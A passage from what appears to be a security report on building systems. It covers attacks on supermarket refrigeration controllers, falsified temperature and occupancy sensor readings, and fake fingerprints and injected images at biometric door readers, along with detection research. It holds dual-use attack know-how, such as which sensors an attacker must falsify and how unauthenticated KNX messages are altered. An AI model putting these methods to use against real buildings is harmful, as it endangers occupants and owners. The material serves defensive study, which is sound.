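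Together they make a reasonable case, and the French services may well have more evidence that they chose not to publish. The history also fits. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from American agencies, describes attacks on industrial controllers in local government, water and energy. The agencies write that they had earlier reported similar activity by the same Iranian unit. In *France Is Latest Victim of Iranian Cyber Sabotage First Unleashed on Israel*, Ben Am (2026) connects the French attack with earlier sabotage in Israel. He writes for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that has long pressed for a harder line on Iran.

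Two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, also claimed the supermarket attacks in a video published on 4 November. DomainTools Investigations found the claim consistent with the groups' record, since both have attacked exposed industrial systems before. But every detail in the video was already public, and no forensic evidence supports the claim. Groups like these gain attention from claiming an attack whether or not they carried it out.

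Romania's national cybersecurity director, by contrast, called the incidents technically unsophisticated and said he did not suspect a state. The lack of sophistication is hard to dispute. DomainTools Investigations calls the method trivial and thinks any individual could have used it. But that doesn't rule out a state, because a state unit can pick an easy method when it works. Shahid Kaveh's best-known operations, for example, were against equipment that people had left open to the internet.

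Some of the disagreement may also arise because people are discussing different attacks. The French attribution covers only October and, as Martin notes, does not address the November wave, which included Romania's incidents. An Iranian unit could have carried out the first attack, and somebody else who had read about it could have carried out the second. By 25 November, The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) attributed the European attacks in general to the unit, which goes further than the French report. A spokeswoman for Belgium's cybersecurity centre had said on the day of the second wave that the attackers might never be identified.

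Someone probed European refrigeration systems weeks before the attacks, according to Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026). CERT-FR also reports that Shahid Kaveh was searching for industrial controllers on a large scale in April, including in France. This makes it unlikely that the October attacks were an impulsive prank, whoever was behind them.

### Commands that looked like maintenance

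The fridge attackers changed defrost schedules and temperature settings, as remote technicians routinely do, and the controllers carried out the changes as usual. The attackers did not need to break the controllers. The pro-Russian groups boasted that they had used no malware, and DomainTools Investigations finds that claim consistent with what happened. The German intruders similarly used a protective password to lock out the owner.

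This makes such attacks hard to catch with the usual tools. A malware detector like Target's finds nothing on a refrigeration controller that has only received new settings. DomainTools Investigations concludes that detection has to depend on context, such as which account made a change, at what hour, and what the settings were before. A small shop has nobody who checks these things. Staff at any one store also can't see the pattern that revealed the October attack, in which hundreds of stores started to defrost on the same night.

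Some of the commands, such as setting a freezer to 150 °C, would not have looked like maintenance to anyone checking. The controllers apparently accepted that setting.

The technician at the supermarket near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests that a program was changing them, not a person. Preminger thought the attack was unsophisticated but certainly deliberate, saying "you cannot cause a defrost by mistake by typing the wrong parameter". Somebody had to know enough about refrigeration to choose the function that would do the damage, but every refrigeration technician knows that much.

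None of the accounts of the Finnish, German, Boston or refrigeration cases describes a defender's controller that used machine learning, and the refrigeration controllers were rule-based. All the harm in these cases came from systems whose behaviour was entirely predictable, including to the attackers.

Nobody knows whether the attackers used AI. The Belgian centre could not say whether those behind the November attacks had, though its spokeswoman described a steep rise over the previous six months in the number of vulnerabilities that people find and exploit with it. The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the fridge attacks "just the foothills" and that his agency expects AI to help hackers find old flaws at scale. A program can change several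 settings a second without AI. AI would help with the slower work beforehand of finding thousands of neglected devices and working out what each of them controls. That would matter for buildings in general, because many owners have so far been safe mainly because nobody bothered to look for their devices.

### When the screen shows a normal temperature

In October and November, people could see that something was wrong because displays showed absurd temperatures, freezers blew hot air, and technicians watched settings change. A more careful attacker might have hidden these signs. Martin recounted in his article on the October attack that researchers at Claroty had already shown, on Danfoss controllers, that a compromised device could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. They also found over 2,700 such controllers that anyone could reach online. Nobody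 has established publicly whether the October attackers used the flaws Claroty found, and none of the published accounts describes a store where the display falsely showed normal temperatures.

This would be a loss of view in the strict sense, and it would have changed the outcome for a shop more than for the blood service. Food in a warming freezer takes a while to spoil, so an alarm can still save it. But if the alarm takes its temperature from the controller the attacker has taken over, it won't go off, and staff will first notice the problem when they find soft food in the morning. The timestamped temperature log that European rules require could then show normal temperatures for the whole night. At the blood service, a second system that the intruders had not reached was still measuring the rooms.

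The false display has some precedent outside refrigeration. The American advisory on Iranian attacks describes activity that extended to the displays operators use to monitor industrial equipment, and that in a few cases led to disruption and financial loss. In all of these scenarios, the attacker first has to get into the controller or the software around it. The sensor still measures correctly, and a cheap thermometer hung in the freezer would show that the screen is wrong.

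## False temperature and occupancy readings

The refrigeration attacks changed the controllers' settings but left the sensor readings accurate. An attacker could instead falsify the readings, so that a controller with correct settings takes the wrong action. Researchers have done this with temperature sensors and some newer methods of detecting people, almost always on laboratory benches or in simulations.

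### What each sensor assumes

Temperature and occupancy readings are inferred from related measurements. When ten people sit quietly through a presentation in a meeting room, each sensor measures something related to the temperature or the number of people, and the system relies on an assumption about that relationship to report "21 °C" or "ten people."

The thermostat probably contains a thermistor, a small piece of metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes with its temperature. A circuit turns the resistance into a weak voltage, amplifies it and converts it to a number. That number gives the temperature of the air around the people only if the thermistor is as warm as that air and nothing except temperature has changed the voltage. Sunshine on the wall is enough to make the thermistor warmer than the air. Security researchers have attacked the second condition, that only temperature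 changes the voltage, which usually holds.

Detecting people is harder. A passive infrared sensor, the white dome on many office ceilings, responds to changes in the infrared radiation reaching it, such as those a warm body causes by walking past. The system treats a room as empty when the sensor detects no change, which is why office lights sometimes go out on someone who is reading. The review *AI-Powered Building Ecosystems* points out that even at its best, the sensor detects only that somebody is there. The ventilation system cannot use that signal to determine whether to supply air for one person or ten.

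A carbon dioxide sensor measures the gas that people breathe out. Once the level in the room has settled, the head count follows from balancing what people add against what the ventilation removes:

people = outdoor air flow × (CO2 indoors − CO2 outdoors) ÷ CO2 breathed out per person

Estimating occupancy from CO2 works if the air flow is known and the air mixes evenly. If someone opens a window, more fresh air comes in than the formula allows for, and the estimate drops although nobody has left. *Spatial features of CO2 for occupancy detection* (2024), a study of a naturally ventilated school, suggests that sensors far from the pupils weakened the link between the average reading and the number of people in the room. The gas also takes time to build up, so the estimate lags when a room fills.

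Cameras come closest to counting people, but they miss anyone out of view and can count head-shaped objects as people. *Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control* (Qaisar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several counting methods on real video from a university laboratory in Beijing. The best method used a language model to correct an image detector's counts and was 88% accurate. The correction also reduced how often the system reported an occupied room as empty, which is worse for the people inside than the reverse error.

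Wi-Fi can be used to detect occupancy in two ways. The simple method counts phones, on the assumption that each person carries one with Wi-Fi switched on. The newer method, Wi-Fi sensing, needs no phones. Bodies reflect and block radio waves, so a trained model can use changes in the signal between two fixed devices to infer that someone is walking, falling or breathing. Radar works similarly but sends out its own signal and analyses the reflections.

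Radar and Wi-Fi sensors both have difficulty counting people who are sitting still, such as ten people listening to a presentation. Existing radar counters follow moving people, so *mmCounter* (Toha, Lu and Nirjon, 2025) detects breathing and slight swaying instead. Its count was off by 0.6 people on average in a familiar room and by 1.1 in a new one. Wi-Fi sensing also has considerably more difficulty counting seated crowds than moving ones (*Fast and Robust Stationary Crowd Counting with Commodity WiFi*, 2025).

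Ordinary errors in occupancy counts help an attacker. If a counter is often wrong by one person when working normally, the controller cannot treat a discrepancy of one as a sign of tampering.

### Interference with temperature sensors

In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) found that radio interference could shift the output voltage of the amplifier behind a temperature sensor, and that the rest of the device processed the shift as a real change in temperature. They tried this on an infant incubator, laboratory equipment, thermometers for monitoring medicines, 3D printers and some consumer temperature controllers, without tampering with their hardware or software.

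The most worrying result came from the incubator. The researchers made it heat its cabin to 38.5 °C in under ten minutes and, in another test, cool it from 36 °C to 29 °C. Neither test set off an alarm. One alarm relied on the same false reading, which it compared with the set point. A separate sensor guarded against overheating, but only above 38.5 °C, and the incubator had no alarm for a cold cabin. The laboratory was at roughly 29 °C, which suggests that the attack kept the heater off.

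The effect on the other devices varied widely. One medicine thermometer displayed 49 °C at a true temperature of 26 °C, while the reading on a well-shielded laboratory refrigerator moved by only a few degrees. In a metal test chamber with two temperature sensors in different places, the interference shifted both readings by similar amounts. Installing a second sensor of the same kind may therefore not expose a false reading, because the two might both give similar wrong readings.

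None of these devices was a wall thermostat in a building. Tu and colleagues found that systems with external sensors and cables were usually more susceptible. Many building controllers have both, so a similar effect in an office seems plausible.

*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) groups this experiment with attacks on microphones, drones, cameras and medical devices. It defines an out-of-band signal injection attack as one that manipulates an interface not intended for communication, so that the digital value no longer matches the physical quantity. This definition excludes two of the attacks from the first section. A warm lamp under the thermostat changes the air the sensor measures, and an altered network message involves an interface meant for communication. Here the air in the room is at 19 °C and the message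 is not altered in transit, but the device wrote the wrong temperature into it.

Encryption and authentication therefore do not help. They can prove that a message came from the thermostat and was not changed on the way, but as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain, no one can authenticate the measurement itself. The secure versions of BACnet and KNX would still deliver the false reading.

The survey traces the attacks to five weaknesses: resonance, circuits that respond unevenly to strong signals, poor filtering, poor shielding, and software that samples or processes the signal carelessly. It sorts the defences into six kinds, from better shielding and filtering to comparing readings from several sensors and looking for anomalies. Most of the defences were still untested proposals when the survey appeared. Tu and colleagues were among the few researchers who had built and tested one, a prototype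 that detects the interference and flags the affected readings to the software as unreliable. According to the survey, every publicly known attack of this kind had taken place in a laboratory.

### Imitating a person by radio

Wi-Fi sensing has a similar weakness because it infers people's presence from radio waves, which anyone nearby can disturb. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) recorded how someone waving or walking disturbed the waves. They then used a metasurface, a panel that changes how it reflects radio waves, to recreate that disturbance in a still room, as if the person were there.

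A classifier trained on genuine recordings of five activities correctly identified 92% of new genuine recordings. It read the fakes as the intended activity 58% of the time when the researchers could take measurements in the target room, and 34% of the time when they worked from a replica of the set-up in another room. Guessing would score 20%. A burglar alarm or ventilation system might not need to distinguish walking from clapping, so a fake read as the wrong activity could still fool it. The researchers also fooled three published methods that estimate a person's breathing from ordinary Wi-Fi devices.

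The attacker must get into the room to place the panel, which is harder in a locked laboratory than in a public lobby. The room must also stay the same after the preparation, so people moving chairs and opening doors in an office would probably spoil the attack. Kortz and colleagues suggest countermeasures such as encrypting the signal reports that Wi-Fi devices send each other, checking that different pairs of devices agree, and preventing strangers from placing anything in the room.

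Hiding a real person may be more useful to an intruder than faking one. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) reports experiments in which a similar surface cut an intrusion detector's success rate from 95.1% to 16.4%. Those figures may overstate how well these attacks work. Kortz and colleagues showed that earlier attacks with such panels were easy to spot in the raw signal, although a detector would have to be checking for them.

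Neither work tested a false head count in an operating ventilation system. Fingerprint and face readers at doors can also be fooled, but they attract a different kind of attacker.

### A ventilation rule with a wrong head count

Suppose an attacker does get a false count through. What it does to the room depends on the rule, and for a common ventilation rule the effect is simple arithmetic. ASHRAE's Standard 62.1 sets the minimum outdoor air for a room in two parts, one for the people and one for the building itself, since carpets and furniture also give off pollutants. Engineers Edge, an engineering reference site, lists the office rates as 5 cubic feet per minute (cfm) per person and 0.06 cfm per square foot:

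outdoor air = 5 × people + 0.06 × floor area

The current edition of ASHRAE Standard 62.1 dates from 2025. ASHRAE's *Addendum a to Standard 62.1-2025* (2026) raised the floor-area rate for supermarkets but kept the two-part method.

If the meeting room has a floor area of 1,000 square feet (93 square metres), the ten people need 50 cfm and the room needs 60 cfm, a total of 110 cfm. If the counter reads zero, the ventilation supplies only the 60 cfm, 45% less than needed. The carbon dioxide in the room would eventually rise about 1.8 times as far above the outdoor level as it would with full ventilation (110 ÷ 60).

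Carbon dioxide would take hours to reach that level. With a nine-foot ceiling, the room holds 9,000 cubic feet of air, and at 60 cfm the system needs two and a half hours to supply that much. A one-hour meeting would end before most of the rise occurred. People might feel a little drowsy without suspecting the ventilation.

A count that is too high wastes energy instead. If the software accepts no more than 50 people in the room, a false count can only move the air supply between 60 and 310 cfm, and the owner can calculate both limits in advance.

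The lower limit depends on how the owner has set up the system. The standard allows some kinds of room, including offices, to go into a standby state with no outdoor air while the sensors detect nobody. In a building that uses this option, a false zero would stop the fresh air completely, so it makes sense to check which version of the rule a building follows before deciding how much its occupancy sensors matter. With a learned controller, an owner can't do this calculation, and many small errors at once might have effects that nobody worked out.

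### Which sensors an attacker would need

Real buildings have many zones and some checks on their readings. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *BIoTA*, worked out which sensors an attacker would have to falsify in such a building to achieve a particular goal. They wrote the ventilation and temperature rules as equations and added the controller's checks as further conditions:

- No zone may hold more people than its capacity.
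- The counts in all the zones must add up to the number of people who came in through the doors.
- The temperature and carbon dioxide readings must fit the head counts.

A program called a solver then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions at once. It either finds a set of false readings that passes every check or proves that none exists, which is the useful result for a defender.

Haque and colleagues applied this to a year of occupancy data from a commercial building with four zones. In their example, 77 people were inside, with 30 at the entrance, 26 in a laboratory, 18 in a room called Warhol and 3 in one called Clemente. The attacker's goal was to raise energy use by 5%. The solver shifted 17 people from Warhol to the entrance in the data, so the ventilation system received counts of 47 at the entrance and one in Warhol. The total was still 77, so the false data passed the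 check on the number of people.

The paper presents this as reaching the 5% goal, but the increase it reports, from 79.69 to 82.23 kWh, is about 3.2%. The false counts also put more than a fifth of the people in the building in the wrong place. The extra energy cost about three cents per ten minutes. An attacker with access to the sensors in all four zones could add about $304 to the annual bill by choosing the most expensive false readings for every ten-minute slot.

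An attacker who couldn't touch the laboratory's sensors could add only about $20. The model assumes that people in the laboratory work harder and need more air, so each imaginary person there costs the most. (The results have at least one oddity: an attacker with access to three of the zones does slightly less damage than one with access to only two of those three, which cannot be right if the solver really found the worst case.)

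The second goal was to raise the carbon dioxide in the laboratory by 25%. The solver achieved this by falsely reporting that 20 of the laboratory's occupants were in the entrance, which cut the laboratory's air supply from about 1,100 to 254 cfm. It also proved that no other pair of zones would work, seemingly because of the capacity limits. The entrance had space for exactly 20 more people, while Warhol and Clemente had space for only seven each.

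Any attack that deprives the laboratory of air by this method has to falsify the laboratory's occupancy count, so that count deserves the best protection. An attacker with access to only one zone fails, because the zone counts no longer add up to the total counted at the doors. Both points depend on a trustworthy count at the doors, which BIoTA assumes.

The model also assumes that passive infrared sensors can count people, although they normally detect only whether someone is there. It treats every sensor as perfectly accurate and assumes that the attacker knows the building's layout, control rules and checks. The attack on the laboratory lowers its temperature from 75 °F to 62 °F (24 °C to 17 °C), and the model assumes that none of the 26 people working there calls the facilities manager.

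### False readings on a real cable

In *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) connected a commercial room sensor to a commercial building controller and placed their own devices on the cable between them. The devices relayed ordinary messages but changed the temperature values. The attack worked because the messages, sent over the KNX protocol, carried no authentication, and it required physical access to the sensor's wiring.

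Cash and colleagues then estimated the attack's effect on energy use in a simulated building with the weather of a July day in Orlando, Florida. Without an attack, cooling the building from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. took 1,303.70 kWh. They tried adding a fixed error, such as 1 °C, to the temperature reading, and replacing the reading with a constant just above the set point. Both raised the energy use of the fans, the pump and the chiller, an effect the researchers call huge.

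Even a tiny constant error could matter, because a controller with the integral term from the first section keeps adding up the shortfall for as long as it lasts. If the reading never reaches the set point, the controller keeps increasing the cooling until the equipment reaches its limit. But a room thermometer that shows exactly the same value all day is suspicious, and a simple check would catch it.

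The simulation probably overstates the effect for an ordinary office. The simulated building has a single air handler serving one zone of 29,750 cubic metres, about the size of a hall 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 6 metres high, so one false temperature reading affects the whole space. In the six-storey office block, a false reading from one thermostat would overcool only one room.

The detection method may be worth more than the energy estimate. A device that receives a message, changes it and sends it on disturbs the rhythm of the traffic, even if the new temperature looks perfectly normal. So the researchers ignored the temperatures and measured the gaps between messages. They compared the pattern of gaps in each stretch of traffic with the patterns from normal operation, using a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

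JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q

P and Q give the share of gaps of each length in the two stretches, and KL measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The result is 0 if the patterns are identical and approaches 1 as they grow more different. A classifier trained on these scores identified every test sample correctly, even with five minutes of traffic. Simpler measures, such as the average gap, did worse because a few unusually long gaps could distort them.

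The perfect score is a modest result because it covers only one sensor and one controller. The training data came from one day with the attack and one day without it. The classifier was not exposed to other attacks or to a busy network with hundreds of devices, where message timing changes when someone installs a new one. The method also detects only a device placed between the sensor and the controller. If an attacker uses interference on the sensor or puts a lamp under the thermostat, the messages keep their usual timing. Detecting these attacks would require comparing the reading with a building model's prediction.

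### From the bench to a building

BIoTA assumes that an attacker can falsify building sensors, and cites an incubator experiment by Tu and colleagues as one piece of evidence. The experiment shows that the weakness exists in real equipment, but it provides little evidence of how often an attacker could exploit it against an office thermostat. Unlike an incubator, which is a closed box with one controller, an office block has long cables, open windows and many rooms that exchange air. BIoTA's calculations assume that the attacker has already overcome the difficulties these conditions create.

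Some evidence suggests that laboratory tests can overstate attacks on Wi-Fi sensing. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that a learned model misreads them, on models that recognise human activity. Unrestricted changes succeeded 53.5% of the time on one dataset and 75.4% on another. When the changes had to respect some of the physics of radio waves in a room, the rates fell to 27.1% and 19.3%. Even these attacks only altered recorded data and sent no signal through the air. The averages also hide large differences between models and attack strengths, so the drop matters more than the exact figures.

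The simulations may also understate an attack's effects. Their sensors are accurate, while real passive infrared sensors miss people who sit still, and a controller that tolerates such errors would accept more false readings. Simulated occupants also never use fan heaters, which would add to the energy bill in a way that BIoTA doesn't count.

The ventilation rule's arithmetic applies best to real buildings because it doesn't depend on how the reading became false. An engineer can set the meeting room's occupancy count to zero in the BMS during a quiet hour and measure the air still coming out of the vent, which tests the arithmetic without attacking anything.

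## Fingerprint and face recognition at doors

A door reader that misidentifies one person can let a stranger into a server room. Building owners use biometrics, which are measurements of the body such as a fingerprint or a face, because they are harder for a thief to take than a badge. Researchers have been fooling biometric readers with copies for more than twenty years. Readers have improved over that time, though unevenly, and most of the public evidence concerns phones and laptops.

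### How a reader decides

Fingerprint readers, like the face reader in the first section, accept a template if its similarity to a stored one scores above a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the installer sets the threshold at 0.6. At a face reader, an authorized engineer might score 0.85 on most mornings but 0.55 on the day she arrives with a bandaged cheek, so the door stays shut. Most strangers would score 0.1 or 0.2, but one in a great many would score 0.62 and get in.

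The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a vendor's figure for one means little without the other.

How often a stranger gets in also depends on how many people the reader compares them with. If staff hold up a badge and then look at the camera, the badge claims an identity and the reader checks the face against one template. This is verification. If staff only look at the camera, the reader has to search the whole database, which is identification. A stranger then gets a chance to match each person in it:

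chance of a wrong match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(number of people enrolled)

If a face recognition system has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison and searches 1,000 enrolled people, the chance that it wrongly matches a stranger is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1%. The door would then open, and the log would show an enrolled person's name. If the door also required a badge, the system would compare the face with only the badge holder's, so a stranger would need a stolen badge and a 1 in 100,000 false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the search would wrongly match about 9.5% of strangers. To keep the chance of wrongly matching a stranger at 1 in 100,000 when searching 1,000 people, the owner would need a false match rate of 1 in 100 million.

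The formula treats the 1,000 comparisons as independent. They aren't quite, but this matters little, because the chance of a false match can't exceed the number of people times the average false match rate, which also comes to 1%. The average rate is more doubtful, because matching software tends to confuse relatives and people of the same sex, age and origin more often than people picked at random. A building whose staff resemble the stranger would have a higher rate than the vendor's figure.

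The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies ways of logging in without passwords, uses the same formula for people who enrol several fingers. Its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) measures errors slightly differently, by counting whole transactions, in which the user may get several tries, and calls the two rates false accept and false reject. The false accept rate covers only strangers who present their own face or finger and make no effort to imitate an enrolled user. According to the document, the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack.

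### Three places to attack

An attacker can try to fool the sensor with a copy of someone's face or finger, which is called a presentation attack. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) lists getting into a building among the usual goals of such attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a false image into the system behind it. An attacker can also steal or change the templates stored in the database.

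Fake fingers and tampered databases need different defences. Software that detects fake fingers won't stop an attacker who has added their own fingerprint to the database, because the finger on the sensor is real.

### Fake fingers

Before 2002, companies that sold fingerprint systems rarely published tests against artificial fingers. Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, noted that only patents discussed ways of checking whether a finger was alive. According to a news report from the time in the archive of the mailing list Information Security News, the researchers defeated 11 commercial readers with artificial fingers, without using a specialised laboratory. Vance Bjorn of Digital Persona, which made fingerprint products, replied that the result was no great surprise, that the process had worked "in a lab environment",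 and that manufacturers had plenty of countermeasures.

Eighteen years later, some products still lacked effective ones. In 2020, two researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, tested copies on phones, laptops, a padlock and two encrypted USB drives. They made 20 attempts on each device with their best copy. Rascagneres and Ventura, in *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing*, reported an average success rate of about 80%. The wording suggests that this average covers only the devices they fooled at least once, and the results for individual devices vary much more:

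- On a MacBook Pro, the copies worked 95% of the time.
- On five Windows 10 laptops of different brands, they never worked. The operating system does the comparison on all of these, so the laptops shared one good defence.
- On the two USB drives, they never worked either.
- On one Samsung phone, they never worked, but the phone also rejected real fingers far more often than the others did.
- On the padlock, they worked about as often as on the phones.

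Rascagneres and Ventura needed months of work and concluded that nobody could produce a fingerprint copy quickly on demand with their method and budget. They considered fingerprints good enough for an ordinary person who loses a phone, but advised against relying on them for anyone a well-funded attacker might target. That advice could well apply to a server room.

The padlock, the closest thing in these tests to a door lock, also never stopped accepting attempts, whereas an iPhone asks for a PIN after five failed fingerprints. Such a limit mainly helps against poor copies, because an excellent one usually works the first time. A copy that works 5% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding within five tries and a 92% chance within fifty. Samsung's phones allowed fifty attempts in total, which Rascagneres and Ventura considered too many.

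A sensor that passes a current certification test does much better than the devices that failed in 2020. In 2025, a fingerprint sensor from the Taiwanese company Elan accepted fewer than 1% of the fakes in 2,100 transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*. It accepted no strangers and rejected real users 3.6% of the time. Fime, the laboratory that ran the tests, publishes the same figures. But companies announce certificates when their products pass, so this result is weak evidence about the average reader on sale.

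Academic work is of limited help here. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) proposes a new detector and tests it on image sets from the 2019 and 2021 fingerprint liveness competitions. The 2021 set is demanding because the fakes in its test images are of different kinds from those in its training images, but the images come from only two sensors, both at least five years old. A good score on it shows that detection software has improved, but not how well a reader bought in 2026 would detect a copy made in 2026.

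### How laboratories measure liveness detection

Liveness detection, also called presentation attack detection, is the defence against copied fingerprints and faces. Passive detection examines only the image, while active detection adds a test, such as asking the person to turn their head or flashing coloured light on their face.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates for presentation attack detection. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the system classifies as real people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people that it classifies as fakes. As with matching, a stricter threshold lowers the first error rate but raises the second.

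NIST used both rates in the largest public test of passive detection of attacks on face recognition, published in September 2023. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of real people. They named only the kinds of attack that several developers' algorithms could already detect. The results below are for impersonation with still images, and each figure is from the best algorithm for that test.

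| Kind of attack | Fakes missed when 1% of real people are rejected | Real people rejected when 1% of fakes get through |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Flexible face mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 20% |

The best algorithms showed little trade-off between missing fakes and wrongly stopping real people when the fakes were photos or masks, but a severe one for the type 4 attack. If staff pass the office block's face readers 1,000 times a day, the best algorithm would wrongly stop 10 entries and miss 13% of these fakes at the convenient setting. At the strict setting it would miss 1% but wrongly stop 200 entries a day, and a facilities manager would probably have the detector switched off within a week.

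The table also makes the field look better than it is, because no single algorithm was best against every attack and an owner normally buys one. Only a small percentage of the 82 algorithms performed notably well. But Ngan and colleagues found that adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single one in every impersonation category, and that several algorithms did better with video than with a still image.

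NIST tested software on stored images, so the study did not cover injection attacks, or the depth cameras, near-infrared light and active checks that a door reader could use. The results therefore show what an ordinary camera with good software could do in early 2023.

### The newest face tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run tests with volunteers on systems that check the identity of people at home, for example when they open an account. In an early round, four systems stopped every attack, while another missed 88% of the attacks that used a screen or a printout, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median miss rate was 2%.

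A later round of results, published in March 2026, covered six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* described them as far worse than the results for face matching. Eight of the twelve passive systems worked acceptably for real people, but only one met the department's limit for missed fakes. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of the fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. Paravision's product chief called this proof that passive checks are no longer the weaker option, but of the twelve passive systems, only his company's supports that claim.

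Half of the active systems met the limit for missed fakes. One stopped every attack but rejected 6% of real users, just over the 5% allowed. Another, from Idemia Public Security, met every limit, missing 3.3% of fakes and rejecting 4.8% of real users. It took 23 seconds per person, which is tolerable for opening a bank account once, but 200 people arriving at one office door would need 77 minutes to get through.

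Lighting also strongly affects how often these systems reject real people. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on phone pictures of 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of real people, and the researchers allowed up to 3% on the worst of three phones. Seven systems stayed within that limit in office light, four when volunteers took their own pictures with an app, and one in near-darkness. In the most extreme case, a system rejected nobody in office light and 66% of people in near-darkness.

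Howard and colleagues measured only how often the systems rejected real people, not whether darkness also helps fakes get through. But if the lamp at a back entrance broke, the door reader could lock out the night shift, and someone would then be tempted to loosen the matching threshold or wedge the door open.

New attacks keep appearing, and detectors do worst on the kinds they were not built to catch. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes a new optical trick that got past open-source face matchers and liveness detectors. But the tests used on-screen pictures of 100 people and included no living subjects, depth sensors or door readers.

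### What a certificate promises

The FIDO Alliance turns such measurements into pass marks. It combines liveness detection and matching in one number, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is the share of fakes that the complete system accepts as the person they imitate. Its limits for a component such as a fingerprint sensor or face camera are:

| Certification level | Strangers accepted | Real users rejected | Fakes accepted |
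|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

The laboratory tests 14 kinds of fake against 15 people, and the limit on fakes applies to each kind separately. At levels 1 and 2, the test of strangers and real users includes only 25 people, so the vendor must also submit its own data showing that its system accepts no more than 1 stranger in 10,000.

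These limits are generous for a door. A product that barely passed level 2 could accept 7% of one kind of fake, and if each try were independent, five tries would succeed 30% of the time. At level 1 the figure would be 56%. Real products usually do better, because vendors aim well inside the limits to be sure of passing, as Elan did. In practice, a fake that fails once will also often fail again for the same reason. A limit on attempts still matters even for a certified reader, and laboratories switch that limit off during certification tests.

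The limit on how many strangers a system may accept needs similar care, because a face system that accepted 1% of strangers in a one-to-one check would match almost any stranger to somebody in a search of 1,000 people. FIDO designed its limits for devices that check for one owner, so a building owner who wants to use a certified component for searching needs stricter figures from the vendor.

### Bypassing the sensor

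Better liveness detection has pushed attackers towards injection, in which they try to put a digital image into the system without showing it to the camera. Kévin Carta of CLR Labs, a testing laboratory, explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that they do this because good detectors easily spot a face shown on a screen. Attackers can also inject fingerprints and other biometric traits.

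Testing for injection attacks is much newer than testing for fakes. The FIDO Alliance has a rule on injection only for face checks of people proving their identity remotely, and it only requires the vendor to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documentation. By July 2026, the European specification CEN/TS 18099 was the only injection testing specification in operation, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. It also requires tests with legitimate users, so a product cannot pass by rejecting everyone. An international standard should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

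Few vendors have results yet. Burt (2026) reported in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia Public Security blocked every injection attempt in a laboratory evaluation. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one product and the methods the laboratory knew about. More vendors will probably have to run such tests. According to Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, European companies that provide legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services have until the end of 2026 to test for both presentation and injection attacks.

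All of this concerns people who use their own phone or computer, and a fraudster has complete control of their own device. A door reader belongs to the building's owner, and a stranger can't install software on it just by standing in front of it. The comparable weak point at a door is the connection between the camera and the matching system. If both are in one sealed unit, an attacker has little access to that connection. If an ordinary network camera sends pictures to a server down the corridor, someone on that network might replace them, as researchers did with temperature readings on a KNX cable. Encrypting and authenticating the messages would stop that, but CEN/TS 18099 doesn't evaluate cryptographic mechanisms, according to the Swedish standards body's description, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (SIS, 2026). A certificate under that specification would therefore not cover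 the most useful protection for a door.

### The BioStar 2 exposure

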